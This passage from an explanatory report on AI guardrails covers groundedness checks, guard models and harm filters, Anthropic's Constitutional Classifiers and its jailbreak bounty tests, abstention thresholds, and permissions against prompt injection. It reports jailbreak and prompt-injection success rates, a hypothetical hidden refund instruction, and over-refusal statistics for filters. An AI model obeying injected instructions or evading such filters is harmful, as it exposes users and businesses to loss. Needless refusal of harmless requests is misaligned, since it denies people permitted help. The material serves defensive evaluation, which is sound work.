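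Qwen labelled 74.4% of the clean answers as hallucinated, so by the same calculation, bringing every answer up to that standard should have lowered the share it labelled hallucinated by about 19 points. Rewriting lowered it by 28.4 points and deletion by 39.2, so repair must have removed something besides the errors that annotators had marked. Some of it was probably unsupported text that they had missed, but shorter answers also give a judge less text to flag, and the study can't separate the two effects.

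Qwen-2.5-32B also chose which claims to repair, so it was judging edits based on its own earlier verdicts. This may explain why it found the largest improvement.

All three judges ranked deletion first, extraction second and rewriting third. This ranking is more trustworthy than any of the percentages. But an empty answer would score even better, so the ranking doesn't show that deletion is the best choice. Nobody rated whether the repaired answers were complete, readable or helpful.

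### Vendors' accuracy claims

The boldest claim from a major vendor is that Automated Reasoning checks, which are based on formal logic, deliver up to 99% verification accuracy. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, announced their general release in August 2025 in *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025), which describes no test behind the figure. A second AWS notice, *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), words the claim as up to 99% accuracy "at detecting correct responses".

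The product first uses a language model to translate a company's policy into logical rules, which staff can correct. For each answer, three language models translate the stated facts and the conclusion into the same notation, and a logic program tests whether the conclusion follows. In the hotel case, the facts would be the guest's booking and the time she cancelled, and the promise of €360 would contradict the rules.

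The logic step is exact, but the translation can be wrong. AWS staff tried the product on Ryanair's refund policy, which includes a general statement that passengers get no refund if the flight operated without them. The product translated this into a rule with no exceptions, although the policy listed the exceptions further down. As a result, the check rejected a correct answer about a passenger whom the airline had denied boarding.

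The closest thing to a published test of the 99% claim is *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, nearly all of whom work for AWS. They ran 563 questions and answers about policy documents through the check three times each. The check scored 99.4% on "soundness", defined as the share of all decisions that were not wrongful approvals, so a check that never approved anything would score 100%.

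The check approved only 14.9% of the valid answers, and 42.4% of its decisions were right. Of the 179 answers it approved, 10 were wrong. The table counts every answer the check did not approve as flagged.

| Check | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| AWS, three translations must agree | 98.2% | 85.1% |
| AWS, one translation | 95.2% | 72.0% |
| Language-model judge, three verdicts must agree | 94.6% | 67.6% |
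| SelfCheckGPT | 78.9% | 13.7% |

An and colleagues argue that withholding approval is not a failure, because the application can revise the answer or pass it to an employee. That is reasonable for mortgage advice, but much less so for a busy hotel desk. In a separate test on six businesses' policies, three rounds of revision raised the share of approved answers from 9% to 46%. This doesn't show that the revised answers were right, because the same check decided which answers to approve. Each check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average.

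Several hours spent correcting the rules for the Ryanair policy by hand raised the number of valid answers the check approved from 11 to 20 out of 44, and lowered the number of bad answers it approved from 2 to 0 out of 18. With only 18 bad answers, the true rate of wrongful approval could still be as high as 15%. Also, only about a third of the test questions were kept out of the correction process.

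An and colleagues created most of the bad answers in the main test mechanically, for example by removing a condition or reversing a conclusion, and they acknowledge that real errors may look different. They also haven't released the modified test set, so outsiders can't repeat the experiment. No independent test of the product appears to have been published.

Ordinary groundedness services have had some outside testing, but mostly by other vendors. Shelf's *Exposing the Limitations of Azure Groundedness Service in Detecting Hallucinations* reports that Microsoft's service caught 35% of artificially created errors and that 27% of its flags were wrong. *Deepchecks* (2026) compares the company's own check with two competing methods on three datasets, one of which contains errors generated by GPT-4, and the company's check comes first on all three. Fiddler's *2025 benchmarks report* (2025) also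 ranks the company's own models as the most accurate in a comparison that includes Amazon and Microsoft.

Some published tests don't cover the product itself. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) describes a system from the software company FlowX, but the experiment tests a simplified stand-in that matches values in the answer to values in the source. The production version, which is not available outside the company, also includes a language-model judge.

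## Filtering harmful content

A harmful-content filter usually has to detect abuse, advice on self-harm or weapon instructions from the text alone, whereas a groundedness check compares an answer with a document.

### Four kinds of filter

The simplest filter is a list of forbidden words or patterns. It takes very little computation and works well for text with a fixed form, such as card numbers. Harmful statements rarely have a fixed form. A word list would pass the sentence "disabled children should not be allowed in public schools" because it contains no slur. Language models can make the same mistake. Hu (2026) found in *Safety-Flag* that the small model OLMo-2-7B let this sentence through, while two other models flagged a harmless one about coming out to one's parents.

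Developers train guard models on labelled examples from a fixed list of harm categories. When Llama Guard 3 labels a text unsafe, it also outputs the categories that the text violates. Guard models tend to be weak on harms outside their list.

Developers can also give a general model a written policy in its prompt and ask whether a text breaks it. A hotel chain could add a rule against discussing other guests' stays and apply it the same day, without any training. However, the results can depend on how the question is asked. Hu asked models to answer A for "flag" and B for "do not flag", then swapped the letters. In 4 of 12 combinations of model and test set, the swap changed the main type of error from false alarms to misses, or from misses to false alarms.

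Finally, a probe reads the model's activations, the numbers that the model computes internally as it processes text. The simplest probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

probability of harm = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations, w and b are learned, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. A probe adds little computation because the model has already computed the activations. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a probe on a medium-sized open model needs about 377,000 calculations per token, compared with 8 billion for even a small separate model. But using a probe requires access to the model's internals, which most customers of commercial models don't have.

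### Questions, answers and whole exchanges

An input filter can stop a request before the model processes it, but it can't take into account how the model would have replied. An output filter may read the reply alone, while a whole-exchange filter reads it together with the question, which takes more computation. The one that Cunningham and colleagues tested used 50% more than separate input and output filters, partly because it checked the replies with a larger model.

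Most chat applications stream answers, showing each word as the model writes it, which complicates output filtering. Checking the complete answer first would make users wait, but a filter that runs during streaming can't take back what they have already read. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained an output filter that estimates after every token how likely the full answer is to be harmful. The application stops the stream as soon as the estimate passes a threshold. In one of their tests, a software fault let through up to 128 more tokens after the filter had flagged an answer, so developers need to test the whole application as well as the filter.

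Checking every token also makes false alarms more likely, because one stray high score is enough to end a long, harmless answer. Cunningham and colleagues reduced this problem by training their probe on scores averaged over 16 tokens and using a running average in operation.

### Moving the threshold

Most guard models and probes produce a score, and the application blocks text that scores above a threshold. Suppose a guest jokes about killing her husband for forgetting the passports, and a filter scores the joke 0.4, an open threat against a receptionist 0.7, and a veiled threat 0.3. A threshold of 0.5 lets the joke through but misses the veiled threat. A threshold of 0.2 catches both threats but also blocks the joke. Because the joke scores higher than the veiled threat, no threshold gets all three right, and the application would need a better filter.

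Some guard models offer a choice of strictness. According to *ExpGuard* (2026), the Aegis guard model has a defensive version that treats borderline content as unsafe and a permissive version that treats it as safe. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard labels some content "controversial", and a strict mode counts that content as harmful.

Developers can also set limits on false alarms and then look for the filter thresholds that catch the most harmful content within those limits. Sharma and colleagues did this for an input filter paired with an output filter. Under one of their limits, the two filters could raise the false alarm rate by at most 0.5 percentage points on longer conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chats.

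The best choice depends on how common harmful messages are and how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Hu combines these in one formula:

cost = (1 − b) × f + b × k × m

where b is the share of messages that are harmful, f the false alarm rate, m the miss rate, and k how many times worse a miss is. The table applies the formula to three of the models Hu tested, assuming that 5% of messages are harmful:

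| Model | False alarms | Misses | Cost if k = 1 | Cost if k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 9.8% | 54.1% | 0.120 | 0.364 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 18.6% | 8.7% | 0.181 | 0.220 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.7% | 24.9% | 0.067 | 0.179 |

OLMo does better than Qwen when missing a harmful message and flagging a harmless one are equally bad, even though it misses more than half of the harmful messages. Qwen does better when a miss is ten times worse. GPT-4.1-mini beats both in either case, so the choice of model can matter more than the trade-off between the two errors.

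An application can send uncertain cases to a person instead of blocking them. When Hu set aside the half of the items on which Qwen2.5-32B was least confident, its error rate on the rest fell from 13.6% to 4.4%. OLMo's fell only from about 32% to 24.7%, because it often gave wrong answers with high confidence. Few companies could afford to have people read half of all messages.

### From Llama Guard to current guard models

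In 2023, Meta released Llama Guard, a language model trained to label users' prompts and models' replies. Two new versions followed in 2024. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) describes the later Llama Guard 4 as a 12-billion-parameter model that can also check images.

Other developers adopted the same design. Aegis is the original Llama Guard with further training. Google's ShieldGemma comes in sizes from 2 to 27 billion parameters. WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, also labels whether a reply is a refusal. Granite Guardian follows IBM's own list of AI risks. Qwen3Guard is among the newer models, and its smallest version has 0.6 billion parameters.

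### Comparisons on the same data

Filter developers usually publish results on test sets they chose themselves. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), whose authors don't sell guardrails, compared 33 filters from 17 developers, including guard models, specialised attack detectors and general models with a moderation prompt. Its main test of requests has 1,100 harmful requests in 11 categories and 300 harmless ones. A matching test of answers has 1,000 harmful answers and 300 harmless ones.

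| Filter | Harmful requests caught | False alarms | Harmful answers caught | False alarms | Seconds per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B, strict (guard model) | 94.9% | 0.0% | 95.8% | 0.0% | 0.19 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen (guard model) | 92.9% | under 1% | 94.3% | 0.3% | under 0.25 |
| gpt-oss-120b (general model) | 93.5% | 0.3% | 94.6% | 0.2% | 0.72 |
| Ministral 3B (general model) | 92.9% | 1.7% | 96.1% | 6.9% | 0.43 |

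The best guard models and the best general models caught about the same share of harmful content. The clearest difference was speed, with the typical guard model about five times as fast as the typical general one.

The false alarm rates are probably lower than most applications would see, because Waibl and colleagues left out borderline content. A filter that raises no false alarms on 300 harmless requests could also still have a true false alarm rate of up to about 1%. Where harmful requests are rare, a 1% rate would make most flags wrong, as the base-rate calculation showed.

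In the first run of the test, Ministral 3B had the highest catch rate by a wide margin, at about 97%. Waibl and colleagues doubted this result because a model from the same family had written some of the harmful requests. After other software paraphrased those requests, Ministral's rate fell to 94%, while no other filter's score changed much.

Guard models did worse on harder material. Hu took about 200 items from each of seven public test sets, half harmful and half harmless, including some harmless items that sound dangerous. On six of these sets, Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of the harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. The type of harm explains some of these misses. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types, and it missed most of the harmful items in BeaverTails, a test set with 14 categories.

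All four guard models in Hu's test raised fewer false alarms than the six general models on average (32.9%). But Llama-3.1-8B raised this average considerably by flagging 85% of harmless items. Without it, the general models' average over all seven sets falls to 22%. Most of the general models are also small and old, so the comparison is weak evidence about current large ones.

Specialised filters did much worse than general models at recognising harmless requests phrased like jailbreaks, which are attempts to get round a model's safeguards. On such requests, Waibl and colleagues found a median false alarm rate of 50.4% for specialised filters and 14.2% for general models. Lakera Guard, a commercial product, caught 95.3% of the attacks but also flagged 81.9% of the harmless requests. What counts as a false alarm depends partly on the company using the filter, since it may want to block anything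 that looks like an attack. Among general models, newer versions mostly raised fewer false alarms without catching more attacks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 77.7% of the attacks with a false alarm rate of 14.4%, compared with 76.6% and 25.6% for Sonnet 4.5.

The ranking reversed for prompt injection. The specialised detector PIGuard caught 92.1% of cases with 0.3% false alarms, while no general model caught more than 69.2%. Waibl and colleagues asked the general models to look for harm rather than injection, so prompting them to look for injection might narrow the gap.

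*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, November 2025) found that Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy fell from 91.0% on public benchmark prompts to 33.8% on new ones. The same guard model led the BELLS-O test of harmful requests in 2026, so ranking first on one test is weak evidence of how well a guard model will do on another.

### Languages other than English

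*Unlocking LLM Safeguards for Low-Resource Languages via Reasoning and Alignment* (2025) tested guard models in six languages on a set of 100 plainly harmful prompts. The catch rates below are calculated on the assumption that its published scores are F1 values, which gives a whole number of prompts in every case.

| Guard model | English | French | Chinese | Japanese | Hindi | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
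| Llama Guard 3, 1 billion parameters | 98% | 88% | 85% | 82% | 88% | 61% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion | 98% | 94% | 90% | 90% | 93% | 91% |
| ShieldGemma, 2 billion | 52% | 48% | 45% | 43% | 44% | 35% |
| ShieldGemma, 9 billion | 83% | 82% | 87% | 78% | 79% | 74% |

The two sizes of Llama Guard 3 perform equally well in English, but the larger one scores 30 points higher in Bengali, so a developer who tested only in English would see no reason to choose it. The test contains no harmless prompts, so it can't show whether false alarms also vary by language.

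Other guard models vary even more. *OpenGuardrails* (2025), published by the makers of a competing product, reports that WildGuard's F1 score fell from 93.9 in English to 17.3 in Arabic, while Qwen3Guard-8B in strict mode fell only from 91.5 to 88.2. Llama Guard 4 scored 37.6 in English and 50.2 in Japanese, so language is probably not the reason for its low scores. Its harm categories may not match the test's.

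*Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026) compared the verdicts of Qwen's guard model with human labels on a small sample of replies to harmful prompts. The model matched the human labels on all 50 replies in Korean, 86% of those in Bengali and Telugu, and 70% of those in Swahili. The annotators read Korean translations of the replies, so translation errors may account for some of the disagreement.

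### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, designed its Constitutional Classifiers to stop a narrow range of very serious harms, mainly help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All the results in this part and the next are Anthropic's own.

The "constitution" is a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For example, it permits explaining high-school chemistry and forbids help with obtaining restricted chemicals. Sharma and colleagues had a model without safety training write questions for each item, along with harmful and harmless answers. Software then varied these examples, for instance by translating and paraphrasing them, and another model generated simulated attacks. The researchers added harmless texts, collected from contractors rather than users, to reduce false alarms. They used this material to train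 one classifier for inputs and another for outputs. To cover a new danger, they can change the list and generate new examples.

They first tested a prototype by offering outsiders up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that works on nearly all questions in a field. The test used ten questions, since someone who needs help with a long technical process has to get many answers. About 183 people took part and spent an estimated 4,720 hours. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unrestricted model gives, and none contained more than five fully detailed answers.

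That prototype was unusable because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. A later version covering the same dangers refused about 1.74% and also let fewer attacks through in an automated test. Better training therefore reduced both refusals and successful attacks, which moving a threshold can't do.

The best-known figures come from a third version, which covered only chemical weapons. Sharma and colleagues tested it with automated attacks, including kinds left out of the training data. The attacks succeeded 86% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone and less than 5% of the time with the classifiers. The classifiers raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 of 5,000 real conversations, and increased computation by 23.7%. The added refusals were more noticeable on chemistry questions. The 1.74% figure is a better guide to the 2025 method's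 drawbacks when it covered the full range of weapons.

The same study tested a general model with a moderation prompt in place of the trained classifiers. With all three versions of the prompt, the model stopped fewer attacks, added more refusals and used more compute than the classifiers did.

### The 2026 version

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the separate input and output classifiers with ones that read the whole exchange, then reduced the computation required in two steps. In the final design, a probe checks all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier. For those exchanges, the application acts on a weighted average of the two scores. The system was tested for a month on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in shadow mode, recording its verdicts without acting on them. The probe passed on about 5.5% of exchanges and the full system flagged 0.05%, so the second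 stage cleared more than 99% of what it received.

The table compares four designs. An attack counts as a serious failure if it got answers to more than five of eight questions, each with at least half the normal detail.

| Design | Computing cost relative to older design | Attempts | Serious failures | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
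| One whole-exchange classifier | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large one | 27.8% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then large classifier | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The clearest gain is the saving in compute. If the older design increased compute by about 24%, 3.5% of that increase is a little under 1%, which is consistent with the figure of about 1% in Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

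The gain in safety is less certain. At the older design's failure rate, 198,000 attempts would produce three or four serious failures on average, but one or none about 12% of the time. The attackers' questions and rewards also changed between tests.

The paper compares its refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but its own measurement for the older type of system is 0.073%, which makes the improvement smaller. The final design also refused slightly more than the two intermediate ones. These rates count correct refusals and false alarms together. Since few people ask for help with weapons, many of the 50 refusals per 100,000 exchanges may well be mistakes.

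Combining a probe with a separate classifier is a practical way to make it less likely that both layers miss the same attacks. On recorded attacks, the probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. The probe and one classifier together also stopped more attacks than the two classifiers together, at lower cost.

### Outside checks

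No independent group appears to have measured the catch and false alarm rates of Constitutional Classifiers. Waibl and colleagues left the classifiers out of BELLS-O because Anthropic uses them with its own models and does not offer them as a separate product.

People outside Anthropic carried out the attacks in both studies, but Anthropic chose the questions, paid the participants and scored the results. Cunningham and colleagues also thank the British and American government AI testing institutes and the research organisation FAR.AI for attacking various versions, but give no separate results from them.

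According to a footnote, experts outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the design with a small and a large classifier, although they needed considerable effort and automated tools. The paid participants had found no jailbreak that produced answers to all the questions with detail comparable to an unguarded model's. A reward programme's failure to find a universal jailbreak is therefore weak evidence that none exists. The paper does not report whether the same experts attacked the final design.

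### Blocking questions the model would have answered safely

An input filter can cause over-refusal even when it correctly classifies a question as harmful. The model might have responded safely by declining, warning of the dangers or explaining the law, and blocking the question also blocks that possibly useful reply.

Li and Zhan (2026), in *Safe Responses Matter*, built OutGuard, a filter for a model that accepts images and text. It reads the model's activations and predicts whether the answer will be harmful before the model has finished writing it. Its training examples were labelled harmful only if the answer was harmful, whatever the question. The check took about 0.2 seconds per exchange on average.

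The table shows how OutGuard and other filters performed on LLaVA, one of the two open models tested. The first column covers harmless questions from XSTest that sound dangerous. The other two cover test sets that were not in OutGuard's training data.

| Filter | Harmless XSTest questions refused | Safe exchanges blocked | Harmful answers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OutGuard | 58.4% | 20.8% | 2.1% |
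| LoD, retrained on the same examples | 70.8% | 27.9% | 12.2% |
| HiddenDetector | 74.0% | 75.4% | 15.4% |
| ProGuard | 77.6% | 68.4% | 19.1% |
| QGuard | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |

OutGuard refused the fewest harmless questions, but still more than half of those from XSTest. On the other model, a Qwen model, it refused 63.2%. Li and Zhan added an AI-generated picture to each XSTest question, which may have made some look more dangerous.

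The fairest comparison is with LoD, an older filter that OutGuard's developers retrained on the same examples and labels. Retraining reduced the share of safe exchanges that LoD blocked from 82.2% to 27.9%. Most of OutGuard's improvement over older filters may therefore come from labelling the training examples by their answers rather than from its design. ProGuard inspects finished answers and still blocked two thirds of the safe ones, so reading the answer is not enough by itself. These results are the developers' own, and five language models supplied the labels by majority vote.

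### How frontier models depend on filters

Developers of the most capable models rely on filters because safety training alone doesn't block enough attacks. Without classifiers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet blocked only 14% of the attacks in the 2025 chemical weapons test. Anthropic uses the 2026 system to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI also filters in two stages, with a fast classifier that flags conversations about biology and a second check that uses more compute on the flagged conversations.

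The safety of such a release therefore depends on both the model and its filters. Assessing it requires testing the finished service to see what users could obtain, and testing the model alone to see what it would do if the filters failed. Open models differ because anyone who downloads one can run it without any filter.

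## Default instructions, thresholds and permissions

Guardrails have settings, such as the wording of the system prompt, the confidence threshold for answering, the strictness of a filter, and the tools the model may use. The defaults matter because they apply to every application whose developer leaves them unchanged. Vendors must choose them without knowing whether an application will be used to book hotel rooms or advise doctors.

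A small change in a prompt's wording can have a large effect on how often a model answers wrongly or declines to answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5-mini 4,326 short factual questions. With no instruction about guessing, the model answered 20.8% of the questions wrongly and declined 63.2%. When the prompt told it to make its best guess, it answered 76.7% wrongly and declined 1.5%.

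### Default instructions

Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, tested a cautionary instruction in medicine. They gave six models a set of clinical cases, each with one planted false detail, such as an invented syndrome or laboratory test. They counted a model as hallucinating if it elaborated on the false detail. They then repeated the test with a prompt that Medical Economics (2025) describes as a one-line caution.

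In *New Model, Old Risks*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on GPT-5. The table shows how often the models accepted the false detail.

| Model | Without the caution | With the caution |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the six models | 66% | 44% |
| GPT-4o, the best of the six | 53% | 23% |
| GPT-5, in the later test | 65% | 7.67% |

The caution helped GPT-4o more than most of the other models. If the average gives each model equal weight, the other five accepted an average of about 69% of the false details without the caution and about 48% with it.

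GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4o without the caution, but much better with it. A developer who upgraded from GPT-4o to GPT-5 without changing the prompt might therefore have made the application less reliable. The GPT-5 result comes from a preprint by some of the same researchers, so it is not an independent replication. GPT-5 also now has several successors.

All these rates come from cases that contain a false detail, so they don't measure how often the same caution would make a model question a real but rare disease. A doctor would want to know that before adopting this safeguard. Instructions to refuse harmful requests have a similar drawback, since they increased refusals of safe prompts in XSTest.

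Many developers also set a low temperature, which reduces the randomness in the model's choice of words. Omar and colleagues found that adjusting the temperature brought no significant improvement, and Fan and colleagues found that hallucination rates on HalluHard were largely stable across temperatures. This is unsurprising because a low temperature makes a model give its most likely answer more consistently, even when that answer is false.

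An instruction to cite sources isn't enough by itself to prevent hallucination either. HalluHard requires citations, yet the 15 model configurations that Fan and colleagues tested without web search had average hallucination rates between 53.8% and 85.1%. They didn't test the models without the instruction, so it may have helped somewhat.

### When answering pays

An instruction to decline when unsure can fail in the same way. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

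Models have gaps in their knowledge even if their training text is entirely true. In a simplified mathematical model of the first stage of training, Kalai and colleagues show that the error rate on arbitrary facts should be at least about the share of those facts that appear only once in the text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, a model should get at least about 20% wrong at that stage. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that hallucinations are still avoidable, because a model can abstain when uncertain.

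According to Kalai and colleagues, models keep guessing because developers judge them by tests that reward guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero, so guessing is always the better strategy. Nine of the ten widely used tests they examined give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its scoring guide may rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

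Their remedy is to penalise wrong answers and to state the penalty in the prompt. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns none, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is the confidence the developer wants the model to have before it answers. If p is the probability that the answer is right, then

expected score of answering = p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

This is above zero only when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3 points. A model that is 80% sure can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer. At 70%, it can expect 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points and should decline. (The first version of the 2025 paper gives the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, which is a slip. The 2026 paper gives 3.)

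A developer can also calculate the threshold, t, from costs. Suppose that, compared with passing the question to an employee, a right answer saves the hotel chain €4 in staff time and a wrong one costs it €36 in refunds and complaints. The loss is nine times the saving. Setting t/(1 − t) = 9 gives t = 0.9, so the assistant should answer only when it is more than 90% sure. For an assistant that suggests restaurants, the threshold could be much lower.

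### Right answers lost to abstention

In the figures at the start of this section, GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% of the questions correctly by default and 21.8% when told to guess. Abstaining more often meant 5.8 fewer right answers per hundred questions, but also 55.9 fewer wrong ones, or nearly ten errors avoided for each right answer lost.

Accuracy alone does not show this benefit. By default, OpenAI's older model o4-mini seldom declined to answer, and it got 20.6% of answers right, more than GPT-5-mini, but 76.8% wrong. When both models were told to guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%.

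Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple abstention procedure on four larger models, using the same questions. The model answers each question twice, then checks in a third call whether the two answers are consistent. If they are, the application returns the first answer. Otherwise it replies "I don't know". The figures below are percentages of all questions. The shares for wrong and declined answers are calculated from rounded scores, so they may be off by about a point.

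| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right with procedure | Wrong with procedure | Declined with procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 1 | 61 | 9 | 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 7 | 42 | 14 | 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 4 | 36 | 15 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 33 | 34 | 20 | 46 |

The procedure avoided between two and four errors for each right answer it lost. Ignoring the two extra calls it requires, it would be worthwhile for all four models if a wrong answer did a little more than half as much harm as a right answer did good. It can't catch an error that the model makes both times, a weakness it shares with the sampling methods described earlier.

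The models also differed greatly in how often they declined to answer by default, from about 1% for Gemini 3 Pro to 33% for Claude Opus 4.5. Switching models can therefore change how an application handles uncertainty even if the instructions stay the same. Claude's caution lowered its accuracy, which rose from 37% to 46% when the prompt told it to guess. The other three models gained at most one percentage point.

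Stating the penalty in the prompt is cheaper than the procedure because it needs no extra calls. The next table gives the average score per question when a wrong answer loses one point:

| Model | Penalty not stated | Penalty stated | Procedure, penalty not stated | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
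| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

For Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, the sentence about scoring helped about as much as the procedure did. Gemini 3 Pro gained little from the sentence. The experiment presented the penalty to the models as partial credit for abstaining, which rewards the same choices. A small comparison suggested that the two wordings work about equally well.

The models adjusted too little when the stakes were higher. With one exception, they declined more often as the stated threshold rose. Yet without the procedure, all four had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9, so each would have done better by declining every question. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right. An instruction to answer only when 90% sure therefore doesn't guarantee that 90% of the answers will be right.

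These are hard questions about single facts, and a hotel assistant with the right policy in its prompt should do much better. Fan and colleagues found that models abstained substantially more on short questions than in long, open-ended answers. They also found that GPT-5.2 abstained more with extended reasoning than without it, while the DeepSeek models tended to abstain less. A developer would therefore have to test the threshold on the application's own questions.

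The experiments are better evidence for the advice about stating penalties than for the claim that models still hallucinate because of test scores. They show that an accuracy score would discourage a developer from adopting a useful procedure, but not how often developers have rejected one for that reason. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini after o4-mini even though GPT-5-mini was less accurate on these questions, so at least one developer has not been guided by that score alone. Three of the four authors work or worked for OpenAI.

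### Filter settings

Product vendors set defaults for content filters too. Slack, the workplace messaging service, offers three settings for the filters on its AI features:

| Setting | What the filters are intended to block |
|---|---|
| Maximum | Everything in Default, plus targeted profiling of employees, such as questions about their performance or protected characteristics |
| Default | Prompt attacks, violent language, hate speech, sexual content and other illegal activity |
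| None | Nothing, because no additional content filters apply |

The settings cover the features that respond to what users type, which are the assistant Slackbot, AI search and the tool that builds workflows from a description. Only owners and administrators can change them, so other employees get the setting their organisation chose, or Default if it didn't choose one.

With None selected, Slack still uses safety instructions in its prompts, content thresholds meant to prevent hallucinations, measures to reduce the risk of prompt injection, link filtering against phishing, and checks on output format. The underlying language models also keep the safety measures their developers built in. These measures serve different purposes from the filters, so they may not replace them; link filtering, for example, does not address hate speech.

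Slack suggests that administrators might change the setting because the filters block legitimate work, such as searching for security information. A security team would have good reason to, since its questions may look like attacks. But the None setting also removes the filter for prompt attacks, which the team might prefer to keep. With only three settings, the team can't drop one kind of filtering and keep the rest.

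Maximum blocks questions about employees' performance, which protects staff from casual profiling but might also hinder a manager preparing an appraisal. Slack publishes no catch rates or false alarm rates alongside these settings, so an administrator can learn what each is intended to block but not how well it does so. A trial on a few hundred typical requests from the organisation's own staff would give a rough false alarm rate.

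Model API providers have their own filter settings, which may differ from those of a finished product like Slack. Defaults can also change between versions. Developers should therefore set the filter level explicitly and rerun their tests after an upgrade, so that a new vendor default doesn't change how their application behaves.

### Permissions

Instructions, thresholds and filters make a bad output less likely, while permissions limit the harm it can cause. Permissions matter most for prompt injection, because a model receives its instructions and documents as one stream of text and may follow a command hidden in a document.

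*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* reports that injected instructions succeeded in 102 of 108 trials on commercial models, or 94.4%. They succeeded in all 36 trials on each of two models and in 30 of 36 on the third. The trials used simulated conversations with patients, so the rate may not carry over to other applications or to newer models. Even a much lower rate would be a problem for an assistant that can move money.

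Suppose a guest sends the hotel chain a document containing a hidden instruction to refund a booking in full, and the assistant follows it. If the assistant has read-only access to the booking system, it can falsely promise the refund but can't issue it. If it can issue up to ten refunds a day of at most €200 each, it can wrongly pay out at most €2,000 a day, however often the model follows hidden instructions.

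A filter can't guarantee that every attack will fail. If it stops 99% of attacks and each attempt succeeds or fails independently, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once.

Limits on what the model can do have to be in the software that carries out the action. A hidden instruction may override a system prompt that forbids refunds above €200, but if the payment system rejects larger amounts, nothing the model writes can change that. Similarly, the software can take the booking number from the guest's login instead of letting the model choose it, so the model can't access another guest's booking.

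Limited tools extend this idea. A tool that can run any command on the booking database would let the assistant cancel every reservation, whereas one that only looks up the logged-in guest's refund amount would not. The narrower tool also leaves the model fewer ways to make an accidental error.

An assistant with read-only access to every guest's record may still disclose one in a reply, so developers need to limit what it can read as well as what it can change. A model that handles untrusted documents is safest when it has no access to private data and no way to send data elsewhere, but few assistants are useful without at least one of these.

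All these limits make the assistant less useful. A guest who is owed €180 gets the money at once if the assistant can pay up to €200, but has to wait for an employee if its access is read-only. The chain can weigh that delay against a known maximum loss, which is easier than estimating how often a model will follow a hidden instruction.

### Human confirmation

When an action is too useful to forbid but too risky to automate, the application can prepare it and wait for a person to approve it. For a payment, the software should show the approver the actual amount, recipient and booking, along with the policy that applies. A summary written by the model could repeat the mistake or hidden instruction behind the proposed payment.

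Confirmation takes staff time, and people can miss errors. Suppose the hotel chain handles 1,000 refunds and sends the 50 above €200 to an employee, who spends two minutes on each, or 100 minutes in total. If ten of the 50 are wrong and the employee catches eight, two wrong payments still go out, along with any errors among the 950 unchecked smaller refunds. Sending all 1,000 for approval would take more than 33 hours and might make the check worse, because someone who has approved hundreds of correct payments in a row may stop reading them closely.

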